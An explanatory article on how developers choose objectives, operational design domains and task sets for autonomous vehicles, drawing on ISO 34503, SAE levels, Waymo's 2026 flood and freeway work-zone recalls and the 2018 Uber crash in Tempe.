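# Choosing objectives for autonomous systems: operating environment, task set and foreseeable misuse

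## What is chosen when an autonomous system is given an objective

An autonomous system is a machine that acts with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones and some medical devices. Before anyone can judge whether such a machine is safe, its developers have to decide what it should achieve, where it may work, which situations it must handle alone, and what it should do when people misuse it or give it a dangerous instruction. Engineers write these decisions into a specification, which they use to build the system and later to check it.

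Autonomous systems have run for decades in places that suit them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where the builders used physical barriers to keep people off the tracks and a signalling system to control the trains. Nobody adapts public roads to an autonomous car in this way, so the car's developers must cover in its specification much of what barriers and signals do for the railway.

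### One instruction and what it leaves open

Suppose a passenger gets into a driverless car and says "take me to the airport". A human taxi driver needs no further instruction, but the car's developers must already have decided whether it may use the motorway, whether it may do so in snow, and what it does about roadworks or an ambulance coming up behind. They must also have decided how close it may pass a cyclist to save a minute, where it should stop if a tyre bursts, and what it does if a passenger who is late tells it to ignore the red lights.

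The passenger has chosen only the destination. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) explains that "dynamic driving task", a term from SAE International, the engineering association behind the car industry's standard vocabulary, covers the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of driving and excludes strategic choices. Picking the airport is a strategic choice, so it falls outside the driving task, which includes braking, steering and changing lanes and carries nearly all the danger.

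An *objective* is whatever the developers want the system to achieve or avoid, whether they express it in words, as ranked rules or as a number for the software to maximise. "Reach the airport" and "do not hit anyone" are both objectives, and they can conflict. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) imagine an automated car trying to cross a busy market square where people wander across the road. The safest course is to wait until the way ahead is completely clear, which could take hours. Creeping forward makes better progress but endangers people a little more. Neither objective specifies how much the car should creep forward, so a default in the software will determine this unless the developers decide it deliberately.

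A driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which its developers designed it to work, such as city streets and the ring road, up to 80 km/h, without snow. ISO 34503, an international standard, classifies such conditions. The *operating environment* is what the car actually meets, and snow can fall on a car whose ODD excludes it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, treats this gap as a source of danger in itself. SCSC (2022) points out that most testing assumes a system is inside its intended domain, while open surroundings make it more likely to stray outside. Its guidance also describes a subtler case, in which a car carries several kinds of sensor so that it can survive the loss of one, but some of them work poorly in fog. Nothing bad happens at first, but one more failure could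 now cause a crash, even though the car nominally still has spare sensors.

The car's *task set* is the situations and manoeuvres it must handle by itself within the ODD, such as joining the ring road or making way for the ambulance. An ODD of "city streets in daylight" doesn't specify whether the car can turn across oncoming traffic on those streets, so the task set has to. Even a single entry can be hard to write down. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should return to the left-hand side promptly but not "cut in", with no distance or time given. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that people learning to drive spend much of their training on special cases like this one, and that driving tests largely check whether candidates interpret the rules in the same way. A developer has to replace both the rule and the training with something a computer can evaluate.

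The order to ignore red lights is an example of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use that the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Legal definitions differ in detail. Developers can predict that a passenger running late for a flight might give this order, so they can decide beforehand that the car will refuse it. SCSC notes that a fault in one part of a system may also lead an operator to misuse the system to try to get the job done, so it treats faults and misuse under one heading.

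What remains is to turn all this into something testable. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm arising from what the system does or fails to do, and the car stopping too late is an obvious one. A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what the system must do, or how rarely it may fail, for the risk to be acceptable. "Do not hit anyone" is an objective, but no finite set of tests could show that the car meets it. "At 50 km/h, detect a pedestrian at least 35 metres ahead" is a requirement. The figure comes from the distance a car needs to stop,

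d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. Take a delay of half a second. On a dry road that allows a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres. On a wet road that allows half as much, it needs about 35. (The numbers are illustrative.) So a developer who adds rain to the ODD has also, whether or not anyone noticed, raised what the sensors must do by two thirds.

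Someone must also decide how the system should handle the burst tyre. A driving system that cannot or should not continue its trip should reach a stable, stopped state, called the *minimal risk condition*. The rule "stop the car" is too crude for this, because the car could halt in a motorway lane or on a level crossing, to use SCSC's examples.

### Who is watching the road

How much these choices matter depends on whether a person is ready to correct them. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives the usual scale for describing this in road vehicles, with six levels numbered 0 to 5. The most important boundary here is between Levels 2 and 3.

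A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises continually and steps in when needed. Regulators and engineers commonly call this *driver assistance*, although SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition, used that name only for Level 1, where the system handles either steering or speed. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system* (ADS), hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, with no human watching the road. At Level 3, a person must still take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the system can keep risk down without a human taking over, but only under defined conditions. At Level 5, it can do so in all conditions in which people can drive. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses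 the robotaxi company Waymo's cars as the present-day example of Level 4. The airport car is also Level 4.

An SAE level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car may operate at two levels on the same trip. The level also describes the role that the design gives the human, whatever the human is actually doing. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A higher level does not mean a safer car. SAE states that the document is not a safety standard, and it leaves the "defined conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 for others to specify.

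A gap in the specification often does no harm when a competent driver is supervising, because the driver fills it without noticing. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate how much people fill in with a warehouse example. Engineers wanted software to construct a robot's controller automatically from a written specification, which required that the robot never hit a wall. The software reported that no such controller could exist, because nobody had specified that walls stay still, so it had to allow for a wall moving and striking the robot. Once the engineers added the assumption that walls don't move, which a human worker would make without being told, the software found that a controller was possible.

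That gap was discovered at once and did no harm. A gap in a driving specification may stay hidden until a car on the road meets a case the specification omits, and at Level 4 no one in the car is responsible for noticing. According to SCSC, today's safety-related systems also often depend on human intervention when several things fail together. Without that human, the system has to handle these combined failures itself, and its developers have to decide how.

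Developers of driver assistance systems are still responsible for safety, because a human supervisor is a limited safeguard. People sometimes override a machine because they have misread the situation. In SCSC's words, "a system cannot be made safe by asking people to perform unreasonable actions". Developers of a Level 2 system face most of the questions that the airport trip raises, and must also ask how much attention they can count on from an ordinary driver after an hour of uneventful motorway.

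### Three reasons for running a red light

The car might drive through a red light on its way to the airport because a camera has failed. That is a faulty part, and the remedy is to repair the camera or add a second one.

Or perhaps every part worked and the car did what its developers had specified, which was to let a passenger's spoken command override traffic signals. In that case the objective was wrong, and a new camera would not fix it. Better software might only make the car follow the bad rule more reliably.

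Another possibility is that the developers rightly required the car to stop at every red light and the camera worked, but the image-recognition software mistook the red lamp, with a low sun behind it, for a green one. In that case the objective was correct, but the system failed to meet it. SCSC identifies this kind of silent failure, in which software misclassifies something with full confidence, as a particular concern with machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples. Better training data or an independent check on the software's output may help.

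To a bystander, the three cases look identical. But they need very different remedies, and investigators looking for something broken can easily miss a wrong objective. SCSC cites an accident in conventional aviation in which software prevented the use of an aircraft's thrust reversers although the aircraft was already on the ground. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The aircraft ran off the runway and people died. If the software ran as written, the mistake was in the condition set for releasing the reversers. SCSC also concludes that a designer cannot simply class every human attempt to oppose the machine as misuse, since here the human was right.

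Machine learning makes it harder to tell whether a system was given the wrong objective or achieved the right one badly. SCSC notes that developers who train a system on examples leave many of its requirements implicit in the data, where older safety practice would have derived them step by step in writing. Abeywickrama and colleagues mention software for detecting COVID-19 in chest images that reached high accuracy by using irrelevant features instead of signs of the disease. One could say that the developers chose the wrong objective, accuracy on those images, and the software achieved it, or that the objective was always to diagnose the disease and the software did it badly. Which description is fair depends on what the developers wrote down beforehand, and if they wrote nothing, investigators can only argue about what they meant.

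### Specification as a problem of its own

Safety engineers have always written specifications, but some have come to see writing them for autonomous systems as an unsolved problem. SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* states that current safety management practices and standards do not adequately address these systems, and the group's guidance starts from that position.

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019), the first edition of the group's guidance, covers only the first of three planned levels: the individual computation, the architecture that combines computations, and the whole system with its effects on the world. The chapters on what the whole system should do, which would cover objectives in the sense of the airport trip, are placeholders. The group wanted comments on one level before writing the others, and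 thought readers would find the computation easiest to engage with.

SCSC added the whole-system level in 2020, and the most relevant item here is in the 2022 edition, "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", where "platform" means the complete vehicle or device. (SCSC's "objectives" are goals for the people who assure safety, not for the machine.) SCSC reasons that nobody can argue that a system is acceptably safe until someone has defined the phrase for that system in its intended domain. Without that definition, a *safety case*, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, has no defined standard to meet. The neighbouring items are for developers to justify each use of autonomy-related techniques, keep behaviour safe under faults and foreseeable misuse, and keep monitoring for new hazards once the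 system is in service.

SCSC said in 2022 that its objectives were based far more on theory than on practice and were not yet "proven through use". But several projects had applied them by then, and that experience led the group to reword the item on acceptably safe behaviour and drop the next one as redundant. SCSC published a fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in 2024.

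Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a research roadmap after a September 2021 workshop in a British programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. It sets out ten open challenges, which extend beyond safety. They ask how to specify the behaviour of the people around a machine, how to revise a specification as the machine and its surroundings change, how to find what a specification has left out, and how to weigh competing demands, as in the market square. They consider specification still more a craft than a science, and say that developers of machine-learning applications often rely on measures of optimisation and efficiency when they should state what the people affected need.

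The roadmap provides thin evidence. It offers examples and informed opinion, and gives no count to support its claim that the "vast majority" of system failures stem from mistakes by the people and organisations around the system. But its account of current practice in automated driving fits the difficulties described above. It reports that most developers with a system near deployment keep the specification problem manageable by carefully limiting the operational design domain.

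## The operating environment

The benefit of a tight operational design domain (ODD) depends on how its developers write down the limits. The usual definition comes from SAE, and *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a free specification from the British Standards Institution, adopts it almost word for word. The ODD is the "operating conditions under which" a driving system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent.

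Because the definition applies to a feature, one car can have several ODDs. ASAM, a standards association for vehicle testing and simulation, gives the examples of a slow shuttle, whose ODD might be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway chauffeur feature, whose ODD might be four-lane divided motorways in dry weather only. An ODD describes the conditions the developers intended the feature to handle, which doesn't prove that the feature works in them.

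Not everyone uses the term this way. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six definitions, one of which covers everything an automotive system can be exposed to on the road. Under that definition a car could never leave its ODD, so the term would be useless for setting limits.

### Writing one under ISO 34503

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, gives developers a common classification and rules for using it. It divides operating conditions into three groups:

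- *Scenery elements* stay in one place. They include roads, junctions and signs. A traffic light counts as scenery although its colour changes, and so does a bridge that opens for ships.
- *Environmental conditions* are weather, particles in the air, light and the data connection.
- *Dynamic elements* are the things that move, including the car itself.

Each group branches into finer attributes. A road, for instance, has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface.

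Under the standard, a developer who names a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so "rain" includes a cloudburst. If the system can cope only with light rain, the developer has to specify this, and ISO's example sets the limit at 2.5 millimetres an hour. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it except what the text explicitly excludes. Boundaries must be objective, and they may depend on one another or on time. For example, a developer could allow heavy rain for up to two minutes.

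Here is a short ODD for an imaginary city robotaxi, with invented figures apart from the rain limit.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Streets within the ring road with limits up to 60 km/h; junctions with traffic lights; roundabouts | Motorways and slip roads; level crossings; mobile work zones; any lane that cones, barriers or signs close |
| Environmental conditions | Day and night; rain below 2.5 mm/h; a working data connection | Snow or ice on the road; standing water across the lane; visibility under 150 m |
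| Moving objects | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians; the robotaxi at up to 60 km/h, or 50 km/h on a wet road | Trams in the same lane |

The lower speed on wet roads comes from solving the stopping-distance formula for speed. If the sensors reliably detect a pedestrian at a distance d, the highest safe speed is

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad).

With d at 35 metres and the same delay and braking as in the airport example, the limit is about 68 km/h on a dry road and about 50 km/h on a wet one. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², it is 28 km/h, so the developers might prefer to exclude ice. ISO's example has limits of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir's earlier British specification has the same two numbers in miles per hour, so they were evidently chosen to show the format, not calculated like the limits above.

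Real ODDs can be far broader. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), prepared for its California permit, includes freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. It doesn't mention floods or road works. ISO 34503 treats anything the developer doesn't exclude as part of the ODD, so both would be included under that rule, though California's regulations don't require Waymo to follow the standard.

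Waymo also reserves the right to impose tighter "operating parameters" on some or all of its cars, for instance at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. In practice, the fleet therefore has both an ODD, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves, and a narrower boundary that Waymo can move within a day. Emergency officials may also close an area to a fleet through the "emergency geofencing" messages that the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* discusses.

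### Surroundings and events

The table for the imaginary robotaxi lists what may be around the car but not what happens there. Osborne and Hawkins treat the two separately. Their *operational domain model* describes the things a system may have to interact with safely, and an *operating scenario* is a particular set of actions and events as the system pursues its goal. They call these two, together with the system's *autonomous capabilities*, the *context of safe operation*.

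The operating environment is different from a scenario. For example, a row of cones is part of the environment, while a robotaxi approaching those cones at 50 km/h, with a lorry alongside and a van close behind, is in a scenario. ISO makes a similar distinction, in which a scenario adds events, triggers and changing behaviour to the conditions listed in an operational design domain (ODD).

The elements have to be considered together because a hazard usually involves all three. Osborne and Hawkins give the example of a driverless shuttle between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the front lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails, the danger depends on what other working sensors the shuttle has, whether people and vehicles are nearby, and whether the shuttle is crossing a junction.

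Osborne and Hawkins say that a complete definition of this context for an open environment "could be an intractable task". With no supervisor to fill the gaps, the developers need to foresee more. The researchers worked with robots that deliver small packages around an office. For the single scenario "robot follows its planned path", they list twelve complications, including a blind corner, bad lighting, a door in the way and a flat battery. Any of these may occur together, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, not counting variations in how dark it is or what kind of door is in the way.

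Osborne and Hawkins start with a coarse description of the environment, such as "static objects" and "moving objects", and add detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. They reject cataloguing every object the robot might meet, down to colour and texture, because the catalogue would turn into requirements to recognise everything in it, and most of that effort would not improve safety. In the office, they tested sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container under different lighting. No single sensor detected all three in every light, so the description had to include lighting in detail, along with those objects.

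They argue for intractability but do not prove it, and they had tried the method on only one application. The method also leaves unforeseen hazards out of the description, because analysts add detail where they foresee a hazard. ISO similarly concedes that, in practice, a driving ODD "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything in the place where the car will work.

### The argument for restricting the environment

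If nobody can describe the whole world, an obvious answer is to let the system work only in a part of it that its developers understand. The argument that this makes the system safe needs four premises:

1. The developers have stated the boundary in terms that the system can check.
2. The system notices when it is leaving, or about to leave.
3. It then has a safe response.
4. The developers have tested the conditions inside.

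If all four hold, the car is either in tested conditions or responding safely to untested ones. One can write the risk on a trip as

R = (1 − q)h + q[ns + (1 − n)m],

where q is the chance that the trip meets conditions outside the boundary and n is the chance that the car notices them. The remaining letters stand for the chance of harm: h on a trip that stays inside, s when the car notices and responds, and m when it fails to notice.

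When a developer excludes work zones from the ODD, they move from the first term to the second and q goes up, because the work zones are still on the road. The risk falls only if the operator can keep cars away from work zones or if the cars notice them and respond well. Suppose a car encounters a closed lane on one trip in 1,000 and fails to notice one closed lane in 100. A fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will then drive into a closed lane about once a day.

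Waymo's recalls in 2026 provide two tests of the argument. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a recall filing that describes the defect and the remedy. A recall of a driverless fleet usually means new software or new operating limits, and the cars need not go to a garage. The filings are good evidence of what happened and what the company changed, but they are short, and the company writes them.

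### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, which meant that on faster roads they might slow down for such water but not stop.

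The car detected the water but failed to respond correctly, and a better camera would not have fixed this. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so the right response is less obvious than it seems, but driving into water that could make the car lose control was plainly wrong.

The boundary was also hard to check. Water is "untraversable" if the car can't survive it, which depends on the water's depth and speed. Sensors that see only the surface cannot measure depth directly, which is presumably why the filing includes the word "potentially". It isn't clear that floods were outside any boundary before that day. Waymo's ODD statement for California includes all rain, although it does not govern operations in Texas.

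Within hours, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions that raised the risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Waymo would keep the cars away from places that might be flooded, so they no longer had to assess the water. In the formula, this reduced q and left n and s unchanged.

This made the boundary much easier to check, since an operator can look up a forecast and a list of roads. But these indicate the danger only indirectly. Osborne and Hawkins advise developers to monitor the quantity that directly causes harm, such as tyre grip rather than rainfall, partly because nobody can yet reliably forecast the weather at an exact spot. A boundary based on forecasts closes many roads that stay dry, and it does not close a road flooded by a burst water main when no rain is forecast. The boundary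 was still a reasonable emergency measure because Waymo could apply it to every affected car on the same day.

It is hard to judge how much Waymo had tested for floods beforehand, because the filing contains no test results and the field for the cause is blank. If a test had included deep water on a 40 mph road, either the car stopped in the test but not in San Antonio, or the testers accepted slowing down as a pass. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing in May. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied the remedy and would have to file an amended report.

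### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* describes it as the first US company to offer them to the public without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that the authorities had planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

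In Phoenix, the cars did not detect the boundary. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the system failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, or both. The second cause would be a fault in the order of the system's goals. Cars might also continue at speed once inside, so their response was defective too. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

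The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of work zones, ranked them higher against other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

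Waymo used a different kind of remedy here than it did for floods. It tried to make the cars better at noticing and responding to road works, and then restored the wider boundary. The ODD statement it prepared in August 2026 still lists freeways with no exception for road works.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

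On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. A DMV spokesperson said that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide, although the DMV's restriction applied only in California.

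On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall concerning closed freeway lanes and a separate one concerning police officers directing traffic by hand. Press reports disagree about how many vehicles the closed-lane recall covers. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, gives 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Wilkins, who links to the filing (number 26E086), gives "over 4,400", which is consistent with Rivers's count. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall.

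There were again no collisions or injuries. On 30 November 2026, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The thirteen entries in the spring and the eleven in the autumn don't show whether the June software helped. Comparing the two periods would require the number of freeway trips in each or, better, the number of closed lanes that cars met and correctly avoided. Fleet size can't replace these figures, because the June recall counted only one generation of the system. But the autumn entries do show that any testing done before the cars returned to freeways was not enough to establish that they would stay out of closed lanes.

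Excluding work zones from the operational design domain (ODD) of Waymo's cars from the start would have changed little. Developers can write such an exclusion. The entry for *operational design domain* in ISO/TS 14812, a vocabulary of transport terms, gives the example of a feature that works only on freeways with good lane markings and no construction. But a car that drives past a ramp-closure sign without recognising it will also fail to recognise that it has left an ODD that excludes closed ramps. Excluding work zones works only if the car can already detect them, and detecting them is much of the original problem.

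A "no freeways" restriction is different because freeways are on the map and rarely change location. The software can rule them out before the trip begins, so the November pause, though blunt, is a reliable restriction.

### What makes a boundary usable

A developer can exclude a condition in two ways, which need different evidence. If the operator can know about the condition before the trip, as with a road type or a forecast storm, the route planner can keep the car away. The developer needs to show that the information is accurate and up to date. If the condition can appear without warning, the car has to detect it, and the developer needs to show how often it succeeds. Waymo's June remedy included both methods, but advance information covers only the closures that someone has planned and announced. ISO 34503 lists "mobile work zone" as a type of zone, and the location of a crew that moves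 along the road during the night may not match any map.

The system has to detect an approaching boundary early enough, and ISO asks for a forecast "with sufficient time buffer". A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², after a delay of half a second needs about 225 metres to stop. If its sensor identifies cones perfectly but only within 100 metres, the car could make an emergency stop on a dry freeway, at the risk of being hit from behind, but it could not stop gently. The detection criterion should therefore specify a distance and a success rate at a given speed, because "recognises work zones" is too vague to test.

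The developer should also specify how the system must respond at each part of the boundary, and test detection and response together. The San Antonio car detected the water, so it would have passed a test of detection alone. ISO calls for tests inside the operational design domain, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should stay off.

Osborne and Hawkins describe a *reduced* domain, in which a system that has left its normal operating conditions carries on with less capability, for example at a lower speed, instead of stopping. In one of their examples, a robot relies on an infrared camera to work in very dim light (11 lux or less). The robot can tolerate low light while the camera works, or a broken camera in good light, but if both problems occur together and the lamps along the route have also failed, it is effectively blind. Its developers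 therefore have to define the boundary by combinations of conditions, and monitor the robot's health as well as its surroundings.

A sharp threshold also makes the robot keep slowing down and speeding up if clouds push the light back and forth across 11 lux. The remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold for slowing down and another for returning to full speed. For instance, the developers might let the robot resume full speed only after the light has stayed above 15 lux for a minute.

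These demands are hard to meet together, and ISO 34503 helps with only some of them. It specifies how to describe a boundary and requires that the system or its dispatcher be able to compare that description with current conditions. But its scope excludes basic test procedures and the monitoring requirements for individual attributes. A developer can therefore write a correctly formatted ODD whose attributes the car has no means of observing.

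### The cost of a narrow boundary

Narrower boundaries also reduce service. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo's cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas before the pause in November: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Passengers there can still get rides on surface streets, but long trips take longer. Suppose an airport is 25 km away by freeway, at an average of 90 km/h, or 28 km away by city streets, at 35 km/h. Without the freeway, the trip takes about 48 minutes instead of 17. Because each such trip occupies a car for nearly three times as long, the same fleet can carry far fewer people. The flood restrictions have a similar effect in bad weather, when people may particularly want a taxi.

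The longer route may not be safer either. Freeways keep out pedestrians and cyclists, while the street route puts the car among them. If the car's rate of serious harm per kilometre is r on the freeway and u on the streets, the detour is safer only when 28u is less than 25r, so the street rate must be at least 11% lower. Waymo's cars might well meet that condition while they are prone to enter work zones at speed. Once the company fixes that fault, the same restriction could send passengers by the more dangerous route.

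## The set of tasks

The operational design domain (ODD) of the imaginary city robotaxi includes pedestrians. A police officer standing in a junction counts as a pedestrian, so the car will try not to hit the officer, but it might still drive past a raised hand. The task set covers what the car must do about the things it may encounter in its ODD, so it needs a separate entry for "Stop when an officer signals stop."

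A task set can also include situations that traffic law forbids. UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), an early international rule for approving Level 3 cars, originally covered systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h. It allows them only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, but still requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who walks across in front of it in plain view. This is sensible because people do get out of broken-down cars on motorways.

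### The dynamic driving task

SAE calls moment-to-moment driving the *dynamic driving task*. It includes *operational* control over fractions of a second, such as small corrections to steering and speed, and *tactical* decisions over several seconds, such as whether to overtake. It also includes using lights, indicators and the horn so that other people can see the car and guess what it will do.

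The largest part of the task set is *object and event detection and response*. An object might be a parked van, and an event might be its door opening. The car has to detect the object or event, identify it, prepare a response and carry it out. Developers usually add a prediction step, because the right response to a cyclist depends on where the cyclist will be in three seconds. An error at any step can cause errors in the steps that follow.

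Developers of a driver assistance system can leave responding to police officers out of the task set and rely, with some risk, on the supervising driver to do it. An automated driving system has to do all of the driving itself. SAE's definition of the driving task names only the kinds of work involved, so each developer has to list the objects and events the system must respond to.

### Building the list for one junction

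A developer can start with a trip and divide it into manoeuvres such as pulling out, following a lane, changing lanes, crossing junctions and dropping off the passenger. The US Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) recommended a list of this kind, made up of 28 "behavioral competencies" drawn up by researchers at the University of California's PATH programme. Waymo adopted all 28 in its 2017 safety report and added 19 more.

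Entries such as "navigate roundabouts" are too broad to build or test against, so the next step is to ask, for each manoeuvre, who else will be there and what they may do. Suppose the robotaxi is turning left at traffic lights in a city where traffic drives on the right. Its light is green, but so is the light for oncoming traffic, which has priority.

| Who else is there | What the rules lead one to expect | What people also commonly do | What the robotaxi must do |
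|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming drivers | Go straight on at up to 60 km/h | Speed; indicate a turn and then go straight on | Measure each car's speed; never rely on an indicator alone |
| Drivers on the cross street | Wait at the red light | Run the light just after it changes | Check both sides before entering on a fresh green |
| Pedestrians | Cross the side street on their own signal | Start late; cross away from the crossing | Give way; predict a path from how the person is moving |
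| Cyclists | Ride with the traffic | Ride against it, or fast across the pedestrian crossing | Check both directions before completing the turn |
| Drivers making way for an ambulance | Pull over and stop | Edge past a red light to make room | Expect cars in the junction; leave the ambulance a path |

The third column affects design requirements such as sensor range. If the turn takes five seconds, an oncoming car covers 83 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 111 metres at 80 km/h. A developer who assumes that everyone obeys the 60 km/h limit will therefore specify a sensor range about a quarter too short for a common kind of speeding.

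Next come people who direct traffic. The 2016 list has separate entries for police and first responders, for construction workers with stop signs, and for ordinary citizens who direct traffic after a crash. At this junction, an officer may hold the robotaxi at a green light or wave it through a red one, so the car must recognise that a person is replacing the signal. It must also work out whether a gesture is for it or for the bus beside it. (Whose gestures it should obey is a question about authority, which comes later.)

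An instruction also has a duration. If an officer holds up a hand and a lorry then passes between the officer and the car, a human driver would assume that the instruction still applies and wait. The row "police officer: obey" doesn't include this, so a developer has to write it down or train the system on enough examples of it.

### The crash in Tempe

Pedestrians can be expected to cross roads away from crosswalks. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental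 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | The system changed the classification to a stationary vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
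| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system classified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path; it could no longer steer around her, and a one-second hold on braking began |
| 0.2 | The hold ended, and the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
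| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The car detected Herzberg early enough, but its software then failed to predict her path correctly. Uber's software predicted paths partly by assigning each object a likely goal based on its type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, was assigned the goal of continuing along it. The developers had specified no such goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a person's path from their observed movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

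The need for the missing entry, a person crossing away from a crosswalk, was easy to foresee. Roadside signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk about 110 metres away, so somebody already expected people to cross where the signs stood. The 2016 federal list has the same omission as Uber's. It includes yielding to pedestrians "at intersections and crosswalks" and keeping a safe distance from people at the roadside, but has no entry for a person crossing elsewhere.

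Uber's developers deliberately added the one-second hold on braking because the experimental system often raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. During the hold, the system could check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over. After that, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it slowed gently and left any further action to the operator.

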